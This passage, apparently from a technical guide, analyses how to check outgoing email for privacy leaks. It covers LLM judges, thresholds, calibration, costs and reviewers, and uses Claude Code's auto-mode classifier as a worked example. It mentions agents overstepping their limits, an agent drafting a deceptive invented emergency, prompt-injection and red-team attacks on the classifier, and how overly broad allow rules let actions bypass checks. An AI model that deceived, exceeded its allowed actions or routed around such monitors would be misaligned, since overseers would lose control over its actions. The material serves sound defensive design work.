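*AgentLeak* tuned its judge on 200 segments of text that a privacy specialist had labelled, half of them leaks. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.60 to 0.85:

| Threshold | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
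|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.65 | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.70 | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.72 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 0.75 | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.1% | 14.6% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 21.3% |

The trade-off gets steadily worse as the threshold rises. Going from 0.60 to 0.65 lowers the false-alarm rate by 3.5 percentage points and raises the miss rate by 1.2. Going from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the false-alarm rate by 0.9 points and raises the miss rate by 6.7.

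The set contained only 100 acceptable segments, so a rate such as 12.4% can't come from simply counting segments. The table is more reliable for the general pattern of the trade-off than for its exact size.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.72 to keep the false-positive rate below 5%. Whether 5% is low enough depends on how much mail a company sends and what fraction of it is bad.

### When bad messages are rare

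Suppose that a company sends 10,000 messages a day and 20 of them are bad, a base rate of 1 in 500. On *AgentLeak*'s larger test, the judge alone had a recall of 92.6% and a false-positive rate of 6.2%. With those rates, it would catch 0.926 × 20 = 18.5 bad messages a day and wrongly flag 0.062 × 9,980 = 619 acceptable ones. Its precision would be

18.5 / (18.5 + 619) = 2.9%.

If a reviewer spent two minutes on each false alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 20 hours a day. For comparison, the average large company spent over 400 hours a year on false alarms from data loss prevention or email security tools, according to a survey from Abnormal AI, which sells email security (BetaNews, *Human error is one of the biggest enterprise email risks*).

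The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has a much lower false-positive rate, 0.4%, which Anthropic achieved by running a second, more careful check on whatever a first one flagged. It caught 94.3% of attempts to send data out. The same calculation with those rates gives a very different workload:

| Per day | *AgentLeak*'s judge | Claude Code's classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad messages caught | 18.5 | 18.9 |
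| Acceptable messages flagged | 619 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3% | 32% |

The two checks catch almost the same number of bad messages, so nearly all the improvement comes from the lower false-positive rate. But the classifier's rates come from a different task, approving a programming agent's actions. Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions and recall on 1,000 synthetic attempts. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Nobody has shown that an email check can reach a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

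### How often office email goes wrong

A rate of 1 in 500 looks high compared with one official figure. *Case Study*, on email errors, comes from the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which oversees public-sector privacy in an Australian state. It describes a government organisation that sends over 1.2 million emails a year. In 2024–25, the organisation reported 32 emails sent to a wrong address or recipient and 13 with a wrong attachment, or about one reported error in 27,000 emails.

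At that rate, a company sending 10,000 messages a day would make such an error every two or three days. *AgentLeak*'s judge would raise about 1,800 false alarms for each error it caught, and a check with the Claude Code rates would raise about 113.

The true rate must be higher, because the organisation can report only the errors it knows about. In the Abnormal AI survey, 47% of security and IT professionals said they learned of misdirected emails from the recipients rather than from their security tools. Other recipients presumably say nothing. The reported rate also leaves out messages like B and C, which go to the intended person but shouldn't have been written that way. Still, the true rate would be 1 in 500 only if the organisation had reported just one bad message in 53.

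Other official counts don't include the total number of emails, so they can't supply a base rate. The *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* from OAIC, Australia's national privacy regulator, counts 71 breaches in which someone emailed personal information to the wrong recipient, 42% of all breaches due to human error. OVIC's *Incident Insights Report* (2026) covers 529 incidents in the second half of 2025, of which 68% involved errors with post or email. Reporting to OVIC is voluntary, and reporting habits affect the numbers a lot. Incidents involving health information rose from 43 to 199 in six months, which OVIC attributes to changes in how some organisations report.

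These counts suggest what a check should look for first. Staff in the case study had several files open at once and pasted in the wrong details, or accepted an address the software had filled in. OVIC suggests scanning for a recipient who isn't the person named in the email, or an attachment whose title doesn't match the document. Rule-based filters may be able to do both scans without a second language model.

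The base rate of bad messages may be quite different for an AI writer than for an employee. A company can estimate its own rate by having people label a random sample of messages, but the sample has to be large. If 1 in 500 messages is bad, a sample of 1,000 contains two bad ones on average, and about one such sample in seven contains none.

### The cost of a hold and the cost of a leak

A check can be worth running even if most of its flags are wrong, because a leak usually costs far more than a needless hold. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is bad, *c*_hold the cost of holding an acceptable message, and *c*_leak the cost of letting a bad one out. Holding the draft costs (1 − *p*) × *c*_hold on average, and sending it costs *p* × *c*_leak. Holding is therefore cheaper when

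*p* × *c*_leak > (1 − *p*) × *c*_hold,

which rearranges to

*p* > *c*_hold / (*c*_hold + *c*_leak).

If a needless hold costs $2 and a leak costs $500, the threshold is a 2 / 502, or about 0.4%, probability of a leak, so the company should hold even a message that is 99.5% likely to be fine. Elkan (2001) derives a general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

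By this standard, a precision of 3% is acceptable. Each day, the 619 needless holds cost $1,238, and the correct holds prevent 18.5 leaks that would have cost about $9,260, if the reviewer stops every leak.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Holding a bad message also costs $2 in review time. Counting that cost changes the threshold only from 0.398% to 0.400%, but it would matter more if a leak cost $10.

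The costs also show which of *AgentLeak*'s thresholds is best. This table adds up the daily cost of needless holds and missed leaks for 10,000 messages, leaving out the cost of running the judge:

| Threshold | 1 message in 500 is bad | 1 message in 27,000 is bad |
|---|---:|---:|
| No check | $10,000 | $185 |
| 0.60 | $2,755 | $2,485 |
| 0.72 | $1,698 | $974 |
| 0.75 | $1,679 | $718 |
| 0.80 | $1,879 | $447 |
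| 0.85 | $2,370 | $279 |

If 1 message in 500 is bad, a threshold of 0.75 is cheapest, and 0.72 is nearly as good. If only 1 in 27,000 is bad, every threshold in the table costs more than having no check. A check with the Claude Code rates would still pay for itself, at about $91 a day. A company that doesn't know its base rate therefore can't tell whether a judge like *AgentLeak*'s would save money.

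A single figure for *c*_leak is also too crude. OAIC's report includes 13 breaches in which someone emailed a group without hiding the recipients' addresses from each other. The median breach affected 47 people, but the average was 244, so a few must have been much larger.

The company can set a separate cost for each kind of message. If a sarcastic reply like message C costs $50 in goodwill, the threshold for tone is 2 / 52, or 3.8%. If losing the customer list in message D would cost $50,000, the threshold is 0.004%. No judge described so far is reliable enough to clear a message at that threshold, so the fixed rule on customer exports is the better check for message D.

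### Why 7 out of 10 is not a 70% chance

The cost rule requires a probability, and a judge's score usually isn't one. A 7 out of 10 describes how bad a draft looks under the rubric, but the share of drafts scoring 7 that are actually bad could be 3% or 90%. Similarly, *AgentLeak*'s 0.72 is a similarity score, not a 72% chance of a leak.

Asking the judge how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. *Safety-Flag* also asked its six general models to state their confidence from 1 to 10, and recorded the probabilities they assigned to their verdicts. All six were overconfident. Their stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities, but a ten-point scale is too coarse for a threshold of 0.4%.

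The usual measure of this fault is *expected calibration error*. The tester groups verdicts by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose that a judge is 90% confident about 600 messages and right about 80% of them, and 60% confident about another 400 and right about 55%. Its error is

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

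The simplest way to turn scores into probabilities is to label a sample of messages and count. Here is an invented result for 10,000 messages:

| Judge's score | Messages | Bad | Share that are bad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–3 | 9,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 4–6 | 700 | 3 | 0.43% |
| 7–8 | 250 | 8 | 3.2% |
| 9–10 | 50 | 8 | 16% |

For this company, a score of 7 means about a 3% chance that the message is bad. With a threshold of 0.4%, the company should hold everything that scores 4 or more. But the 4–6 row includes just three bad messages. With one fewer, the share would be 0.29%, and the company should send messages that score 4–6.

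Fitting a curve makes better use of a small sample. *Temperature scaling* divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number *T*, chosen to fit the labels. With *T* = 2, a probability of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81% (odds of √19 to 1). In *Safety-Flag*, fitting one such number per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

This keeps the messages in the same order and leaves verdicts at a 50% threshold unchanged, but it can easily change verdicts at a lower threshold. With *T* = 2, a raw probability of 0.1% becomes about 3%, which is well above a 0.4% threshold. The company therefore has to calibrate the judge before applying the cost rule.

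*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that temperature scaling couldn't correct errors that were larger in one direction than the other when it combined several judges' verdicts. Its most robust method was *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the score *s*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*as* + *b*))

Another method, *isotonic regression*, fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It overfitted in that study when there were few distinct scores, so it may also overfit on a scale from 1 to 5. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it with 330 human scores to bring three overly strict judges closer to doctors' ratings. Raising the lower scores squeezed them into a narrower range because the maximum stayed at 5.

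A random sample of 330 office messages would be too small. At a base rate of 1 in 500, it has about an even chance of containing no bad message at all. Companies will therefore have to collect extra bad examples and then correct for the higher base rate, as with Perspective's scores. Elkan's general formula, in terms of odds, is

real odds = odds in the sample × (base-rate odds in real mail / base-rate odds in the sample).

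Suppose half the messages in the sample are bad and a message has a calibrated 70% probability of being bad, or odds of 7 to 3. If 1 real message in 500 is bad, the corrected probability is 0.47%, and the company should hold the message. If only 1 in 27,000 is bad, the corrected probability is 0.009%, and the company should send it. The correction assumes that the bad messages in the sample resemble the real ones. If somebody wrote them for the test and made them too obvious, the probabilities will be wrong.

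A well-calibrated judge isn't necessarily useful. If 1 message in 500 is bad, a judge that gives every message a probability of 0.2% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish bad messages from acceptable ones. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found something close to this when it compared judges with workers' own ratings. Calibrating the judges' scores removed their average bias, but the share of acceptances estimated by applying a threshold to those scores was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the overall error to 0.1 points or less, but a constant that didn't use the judge's scores did about as well. Besides calibration, a company should check that bad messages tend to score higher than acceptable ones.

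A judge that reasons before it answers may leave little room to adjust the threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard model's scores were practically 0 or 1. When the researchers allowed a false-positive rate of only 1%, the model's recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level. A guard that gave its verdict without reasoning had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

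Extreme scores can also be wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its test, made relatively many mistakes with confidence above 90%. If a company sends only uncertain cases to a reviewer, the reviewer won't see those mistakes.

### Four responses to a flag

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the software does with a flagged message:

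| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | The message doesn't go out | The writer has to find another way to send it |
| Hold it for a person | The reviewer may stop it | The message is late and the reviewer loses time |
| Warn the writer | The writer may send it anyway | The writer loses a few seconds |
| Return it with a reason | The writer may fix it | The writer redrafts an acceptable message |

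The cost rule can cover all four. If a response costs *c* when the message is acceptable and stops a fraction *e* of bad messages, it is worthwhile when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *e* × *c*_leak).

Suppose a leak costs $500, blocking a harmless message costs $20, and blocking a bad message always prevents the leak. Blocking is then worthwhile when the probability that a message is bad exceeds 3.8%. For a warning that costs 10 cents and works half the time, the threshold is 0.04%. The company could therefore warn at a low score, hold messages at a higher one and block only those with the highest scores.

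As with tone, when an AI wrote the message, it is usually best to return the draft to it. When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it not to look for a way around the block. Anthropic says a false alarm usually causes only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks a person, or ends the task if nobody is available.

An agent can fix message B by rewriting it, but rewriting can't resolve a false alarm on message A, because the payroll provider needs the account number. A person has to release message A, so repeated blocks should lead to human review rather than an email that leaves out necessary information.

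Message E is different because its writer is trying to deceive. If the software explains that the deadline looks invented, the agent may remove the deadline and keep the invented hospitals, so the company should send suspected deception straight to a person.

An outright block suits the few cases that nobody should approve in a hurry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes sending code or secrets to an outside service in this category. A user who still wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

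### How well people review

Holding a message protects the company only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. Anthropic tested similar attention in 1,053 paid testers, who approved or rejected an AI agent's commands while working on programming tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

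The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that the testers had rejected, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

The testers also got worse with repetition. Their rejection rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

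Anthropic was testing its own product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so they may have been less careful than an employee would be with a real customer list. They were also judging commands, which many people find harder to read than an email about a colleague's illness. The study reports no false-positive rate for either side, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

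Among real user sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose which mode to work in, and a language model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to the classifier.

The testers saw every command, whereas an email reviewer would see only flagged messages, with the judge's reason attached. That should help, but perhaps not much if false alarms are common. If only 3% of held messages are real problems, a reviewer who made no mistakes would release the other 97%. Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, and Anthropic thinks many of them do so by reflex. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. They may have more to object to in a plan, but people probably also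 pay more attention to a question that comes up less often.

A careless reviewer who stopped only 13.6% of the bad messages in the queue would stop 2.5 of the 18.5 that *AgentLeak*'s judge catches each day. This would prevent about $1,260 in leaks, barely more than the $1,238 cost of needless holds. Putting *e* = 0.136 into the cost rule raises the threshold for holding a message from 0.4% to 2.9%.

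A company can test its reviewers by adding a few invented bad messages to the queue and counting how many the reviewers release. If they release most of them, reducing false alarms will help more than hiring more reviewers to read the same queue.

Giving the judge more information may also reduce its errors at the same threshold. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, although Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms changed. For email, the added context could be the recipient's role from company records.

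## What the check costs and how rules and judge are combined

Each fact a company adds to the judge's prompt makes the check more expensive, because providers charge for the text a model reads and, at a higher rate, for the text it writes.

### Tokens

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Suppose a company sends 10,000 messages a day, and for each one the judge reads a 1,500-token prompt and writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. The 15 million input tokens cost $30 and the 3 million output tokens cost another $30, so the check costs $60 a day.

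The company can save on reasoning with a *cascade*, a sequence of checks in which a costlier one runs only on what a cheaper one passes to it. In the first pass, the judge answers with a single token. If that answer is "hold", the judge reads the message again and reasons about it. Here is the daily cost if the first pass flags 8.5% of messages:

| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| First pass, reading | 15,000,000 | $30.00 |
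| First pass, writing | 10,000 | $0.10 |
| Second pass, reading | 1,275,000 | $2.55 |
| Second pass, writing | 255,000 | $2.55 |
| Total | | $35.20 |

The judge writes 91% less, but the bill falls by only 41%, because the judge still has to read every message.

*Prompt caching* makes the reading cheaper. The provider stores a processed copy of the text that many prompts share and charges less each time it reuses that copy. Suppose 1,100 of the 1,500 tokens are the policy, rubric and instructions, which are the same for every message. For Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reusing it costs $0.10 per million instead of $2. Even if the software stores this text again every five minutes, day and night, the cascade's cost falls from $35 to about $13 a day. Having the judge reason about every message still costs about $40 a day, because caching doesn't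 lower the price of the text the judge writes.

The company could also store each draft for a second pass to reuse, but this saves money only if the first pass flags more than about 26% of messages. Storing costs $0.50 per million tokens more than ordinary reading, and the company would pay that on every message. Reuse saves $1.90 per million tokens, but only on the few messages that get a second pass, so the break-even rate is 0.50 / 1.90.

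A cheaper model can save more than a cascade. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic offers for tasks such as classification, costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, so reasoning about all 10,000 messages costs $3 a day. Adding a cascade would save another $1.24 a day, or about $450 a year, which is less than one $500 leak. The cascade's one-token pass may well miss a leak that reasoning would have caught. The company would first have to test whether Haiku is accurate enough on its mail.

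All these sums are small compared with the $1,238 a day that false alarms from a judge like *AgentLeak*'s would cost.

### Delay

Das and Fioretto measured how much longer an AI agent takes to respond when a second model checks its conversations. The agent took an average of 6.03 seconds without a check and 6.41 seconds with Llama Guard 4. A more elaborate set of language-model filters added 2.82 seconds per query.

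Nobody is likely to notice a three-second delay on a single email, but an agent that takes 100 checked actions to finish a task would wait about five minutes longer. A cascade shortens the average delay because most messages get only the first pass, but any message that goes to a reviewer can wait for hours.

Anthropic says Claude Code refuses an action when auto mode's classifier returns no usable verdict. During an outage, an email check that did the same would stop all the mail it covers.

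### Upkeep

Somebody has to keep the policy up to date. Auto mode's classifier treats any unlisted destination as external, so it blocks routine work until someone describes the company's own systems. Anthropic suggests starting with the defaults, adding the company's code host and main internal services, and filling in the rest as blocks occur. An email check would need a similar list of clients and suppliers, updated with each new contract.

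Users of auto mode can add their own absolute prohibitions, but their list must include the entry "$defaults" to keep the built-in ones. If they leave it out, their list replaces the built-in list, including the rule against sending data out.

A test set costs far more to label than to run. Running 1,000 test messages through Sonnet 5.5 five times, with reasoning, costs $30. Anthropic's batch service halves that, and its slower answers don't matter in a test. But if labeling each message takes a person two minutes and costs $2, the labels cost $2,000, as much as eight weeks of the uncached cascade.

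### Exposing the text to another system

If the judge runs on a provider's computers, the company has to send Martin's diagnosis to the provider for the judge to stop message B from reaching the client. The prompt also includes the thread and perhaps a record of what Martin has agreed to, so the provider may receive more information about him than the client would have. Under contextual integrity, this is a separate disclosure to a different recipient, and the company has to decide whether it is appropriate.

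How much the judge adds to the message's exposure to other companies depends on who wrote the message. If an AI agent running on Anthropic's computers drafted it, Anthropic has already processed the text, so using Claude as the judge involves no new company. A judge from another developer may share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but a second provider would handle the text. If an employee wrote the message, any hosted judge may involve a new company.

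For recent Claude models, Anthropic charges 10% more to process text only in the United States, which would raise the $60 bill to $66. This option doesn't limit how long the provider keeps the text or who may read it, so the company has to settle those points in its contract.

The software can also hide some details before it sends the prompt. In message A, a rule filter could replace 30718824 with "[account number]", and the judge could still decide whether the payroll provider may receive the number. This works only for details the filter recognises, so the filter would leave "Martin is back on the drip on Thursday" unchanged.

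If the company runs the judge on its own computers, no provider receives the text:

| | Hosted judge | Local judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the text | The company and the provider | The company |
| Main cost | Tokens, so it rises with the amount of mail | Hardware and staff, mostly fixed |
| Choice of models | Includes the strongest | Open models that fit the hardware |
| Probabilities behind the score | Only if the provider reveals them | Available |

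A local judge needs enough memory for the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, or 16 GB if the company compresses them to half a byte each, plus some memory for the text. The filters that added 2.82 seconds in Das and Fioretto's test used a model of this size and needed more than 60 GB, which requires an expensive data-centre processor. Haiku costs about $1,100 a year, so saving money is unlikely to be a good reason to run the judge locally.

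Smaller models need less hardware but may need training first, as the small model in *QuasiLeak-Bench* did. A local judge also creates a risk if it logs the drafts it reads, since the log would collect the company's most sensitive messages in one place.

### The sequence in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a judge. Each action goes through up to four steps:

1. **Fixed prohibitions.** Rules block some actions and make the software ask the user about others. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, rules that block an action apply in every mode.
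2. **Fixed approvals.** Rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
3. **A one-token filter.** For everything else, the classifier answers yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. **Reasoning.** If the filter flags the action, the classifier gets the same prompt with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and then decides.

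Anthropic reports these error rates:

| | Acceptable actions blocked (10,000 real) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step can't reduce the number of misses, because it reads only what the filter has flagged. The cascade's recall is

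recall = filter's recall × share of correct flags that the reasoning step upholds.

The last term can't exceed 1, so recall can only stay the same or fall. Of the 1,000 synthetic attempts, the filter caught 982. The reasoning step then cleared 39 of those by mistake, leaving 943, and it couldn't recover the 18 that the filter had missed.

It cleared about 95% of the false flags, but it also mistakenly cleared 4% of the correct flags on synthetic attempts and 11% on real cases.

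Whether the reasoning step is worth the extra misses depends on what a leak costs. Suppose again that 20 of 10,000 daily messages are bad and a needless hold costs $2. Cutting false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% avoids about 808 needless holds, which saves $1,617 a day for about $5 in tokens. With the miss rates for synthetic attempts, 0.8 more bad messages get out each day, so the reasoning step saves money unless a leak costs more than about $2,100. With the miss rates for real cases, 2.1 more get out, and the break-even cost of a leak is about $800. For messages where a leak would cost more than that, the company could skip the reasoning step and have a person review everything the filter flags.

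The 17% is very uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier presumably missed nine. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, is about 9% to 30%. For the 1,000 synthetic attempts, it is narrower, at about 4% to 7%.

The interval doesn't account for how Anthropic found the 52 cases. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed aren't included. Anthropic also tuned the filter on these cases, so the 6.6% miss rate is probably lower than it would be on new ones. Anthropic doesn't explain why 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%.

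The 0.4% may also understate how often the classifier wrongly blocks the actions it reads. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 real actions included those that fixed rules approve automatically, which the classifier doesn't read.

Rules that approve actions in advance save money and time, but a rule that is too broad can let actions bypass the judge. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving certain commands in advance, and Anthropic says many of these were broad enough to allow almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode suspends these broad rules. A company that exempted a supplier's whole domain from its email check would create a similar gap.

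### Later changes to auto mode

Auto mode launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Its classifier now applies written rules in a fixed order of priority. *Hard denials* come first, and nothing overrides them. *Soft denials* also block an action, but a listed exception or an explicit request from the user can override them. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't count as an explicit request to overwrite the repo's history.

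An email policy could use the same division. Sending the customer list to an unverified address would be a hard denial. Sending an employee's health details to a client would be a soft denial, with the employee's recorded consent as the exception.

Even a hard denial is a sentence that a language model has to interpret. Anthropic explains that ordinary permission rules, by contrast, are enforced by the Claude Code program, not the model. But a fixed rule can be too literal. A rule about commands that begin with `git push`, which uploads code, doesn't match the same upload written as `git -C <dir> push`. The classifier may recognise both versions, but it may also misjudge either. Anthropic recommends fixed rules for actions that must never happen.

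Before a code upload, the classifier now also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A private code repository may receive confidential material, but privacy alone doesn't make it a proper place for passwords or personal data. This is close to contextual integrity, since the verdict depends on both the recipient and the type of information.

Apollo Research retested the classifier after Anthropic had added context of this kind. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

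Auto mode also has a separate check that looks for planted instructions in web pages and files and adds a warning before the agent sees the text. In an evaluation by the testing company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the evaluation provides little evidence about whether the extra checks helped.

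### Letting either check hold a message, or requiring both

A company with a rule filter and a judge can hold a message if either one flags it, for example by having the rules block some messages outright and the judge read the rest. It can also hold a message only if both flag it, for example by having the judge review the messages the rules flag and release those it classifies as false alarms.

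The two arrangements give very different results on the five test messages. The table uses the fuller rule set and the rubric given earlier, with a threshold of 4. It assumes that the judge knows who the writer is but has no directory in which to look up the supposed finance director:

| Message | Right verdict | Rules alone | Judge alone | Either can hold | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
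| A (account number) | Send | Send | Send | Send | Send |
| B (chemotherapy) | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| C (sarcastic reply) | Hold | Send | Hold | Hold | Send |
| D (customer list) | Hold | Hold | Send | Hold | Send |
| E (invented emergency) | Hold | Send | Hold | Hold | Send |

If either check can hold a message, each can catch messages the other misses. The judge catches the sarcasm and the invented emergency, and the rules catch the customer list whatever story the stranger has told. But a false alarm from either check also holds the message. If Martin agrees to tell the client about his treatment, the word "chemotherapy" will still trigger the rule, even though the judge would let the message through.

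If a message is held only when both checks flag it, the judge can correct that false alarm. But it can't catch anything the rules miss, and it can wrongly release something they caught, as it does with message D. On *AgentLeak*'s test, this arrangement would have limited recall to at most the fixed detectors' 18%. If a flag from either check had been enough to hold a message, recall would have been at least the judge's 92.6%, but the false-positive rate would have been at least as high as the judge's.

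A company can treat rules differently. The rule on customer exports is precise and protects something valuable, so its result can be final. The list of illnesses produces many false alarms, so the software can pass alerts from that list to the judge. The judge also reads messages that no rule flagged, because only the judge can catch C and E.

The choice also affects how much text the provider of a hosted judge receives. Suppose the rules flag 200 of 10,000 messages. If the rules block those messages, the provider receives the other 9,800, but not the customer list or anything else the rules recognised. If the judge reviews only the flagged messages, the provider receives those 200, which are probably among the most sensitive.

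### A model that labels while fixed rules decide

A model can instead describe what a text contains, leaving fixed rules to determine what is allowed. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of this work a model can do. The system in the paper controls which documents an AI assistant may fetch for a user. It doesn't check outgoing messages, but it also has to determine who may have which information.

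Each document has a label with its type of information and the roles that may receive it. For documents about a person, the user must also have an authorised connection to that person, so a doctor can open only the charts of patients assigned to them. A fixed program, which the researchers call a gate, reads the label and allows or refuses access. If the gate refuses, the assistant never receives the document and can't leak it.

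The researchers wrote labels for 105 synthetic documents, mostly from a clinic, and invented 24 users. Pairing each user with each document gave 2,520 possible requests, of which the labels allowed 259. The gate got all 2,520 right, which shows only that it follows its labels.

They then had six language models, in seven configurations, write the labels. The models chose the right type of information for 78% to 86% of documents, but the right list of roles for only 23% to 80%. With these labels, the gate wrongly released documents in 9 to 64 of the 2,520 cases and wrongly refused them in 26 to 100. GPT-5.4 caused the fewest wrong releases but also the most wrong refusals.

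A single author decided which labels were right, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. That can't explain why the same model gave different labels to the same document. When each configuration labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the gate's decisions changed. Taking a majority vote over the five runs didn't reliably help. With Claude Sonnet 5, it led to 66 wrong releases, more than any single run.

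Thornton and colleagues argue that a stronger model wouldn't solve this, because a document's contents don't determine who should have it. They also had the models judge 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, got 87.8% right overall but approved 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

This supports the earlier suggestion that the judge label the information in a message and a table specify who may receive it. The judge could still mislabel a message, and the table could contain a bad rule. The design also doesn't address tone or deception.

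Mistakes about type could do more harm in an email check than they did in this experiment, where all the wrong decisions came from the lists of roles. Confusing medical and financial documents made no difference there because the gate applied the same requirement to both. It would matter with a company's table, because the payroll provider may receive bank details but not diagnoses. The models made most of their mistakes about type on records that contained both medical and financial information, so a judge should be able to give a message more than one label.

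### Reading the writer's internal activations

NeuroFilter, Das and Fioretto's own system, needs no second language model. As an AI writer processes a request, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. NeuroFilter takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

If *s* reaches a threshold, the software stops the model before it writes a reply. The researchers learned the weights from examples of requests that did and didn't seek forbidden details.

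In a conversation, NeuroFilter measures how the activations change after each turn and adds up the movement in the direction associated with attacks. A steady drift in that direction can reach the threshold even if no single question would.

NeuroFilter's check adds about 0.06 milliseconds, because the model writing the message has to calculate the activations anyway. In conversations where an adversary tried to extract details from an insurance agent, Llama Guard 4 missed 65% of the attacks and NeuroFilter missed none. The test used only 40 conversations, with another 40 used for training. One of the models needed up to seven turns to detect all the attacks in unfamiliar styles, by which time a detail might already have leaked.

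The filter doesn't send the text to another system, but it needs access to the writer model's activations, so the company has to run that model itself or rely on the provider to build in the filter. The filter also needs different weights for different settings. The weights for an insurance task and a scheduling task had almost nothing in common, and a filter trained on general harmful requests was never more than 65% accurate on the insurance task. Das and Fioretto recommend retraining the filter whenever the company retrains the writer.

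NeuroFilter detects bad intent in incoming requests, so it can't replace a check on the outgoing draft. In message B, Martin's manager mentions his diagnosis without being asked, so there is no request to detect, and because the manager is a person, there are no model activations to measure. The filter can't verify identity either, because, like a judge, it has only the text. It is more useful against someone who draws out a secret over several messages, because it may stop the conversation before the agent has written anything for a judge to read.
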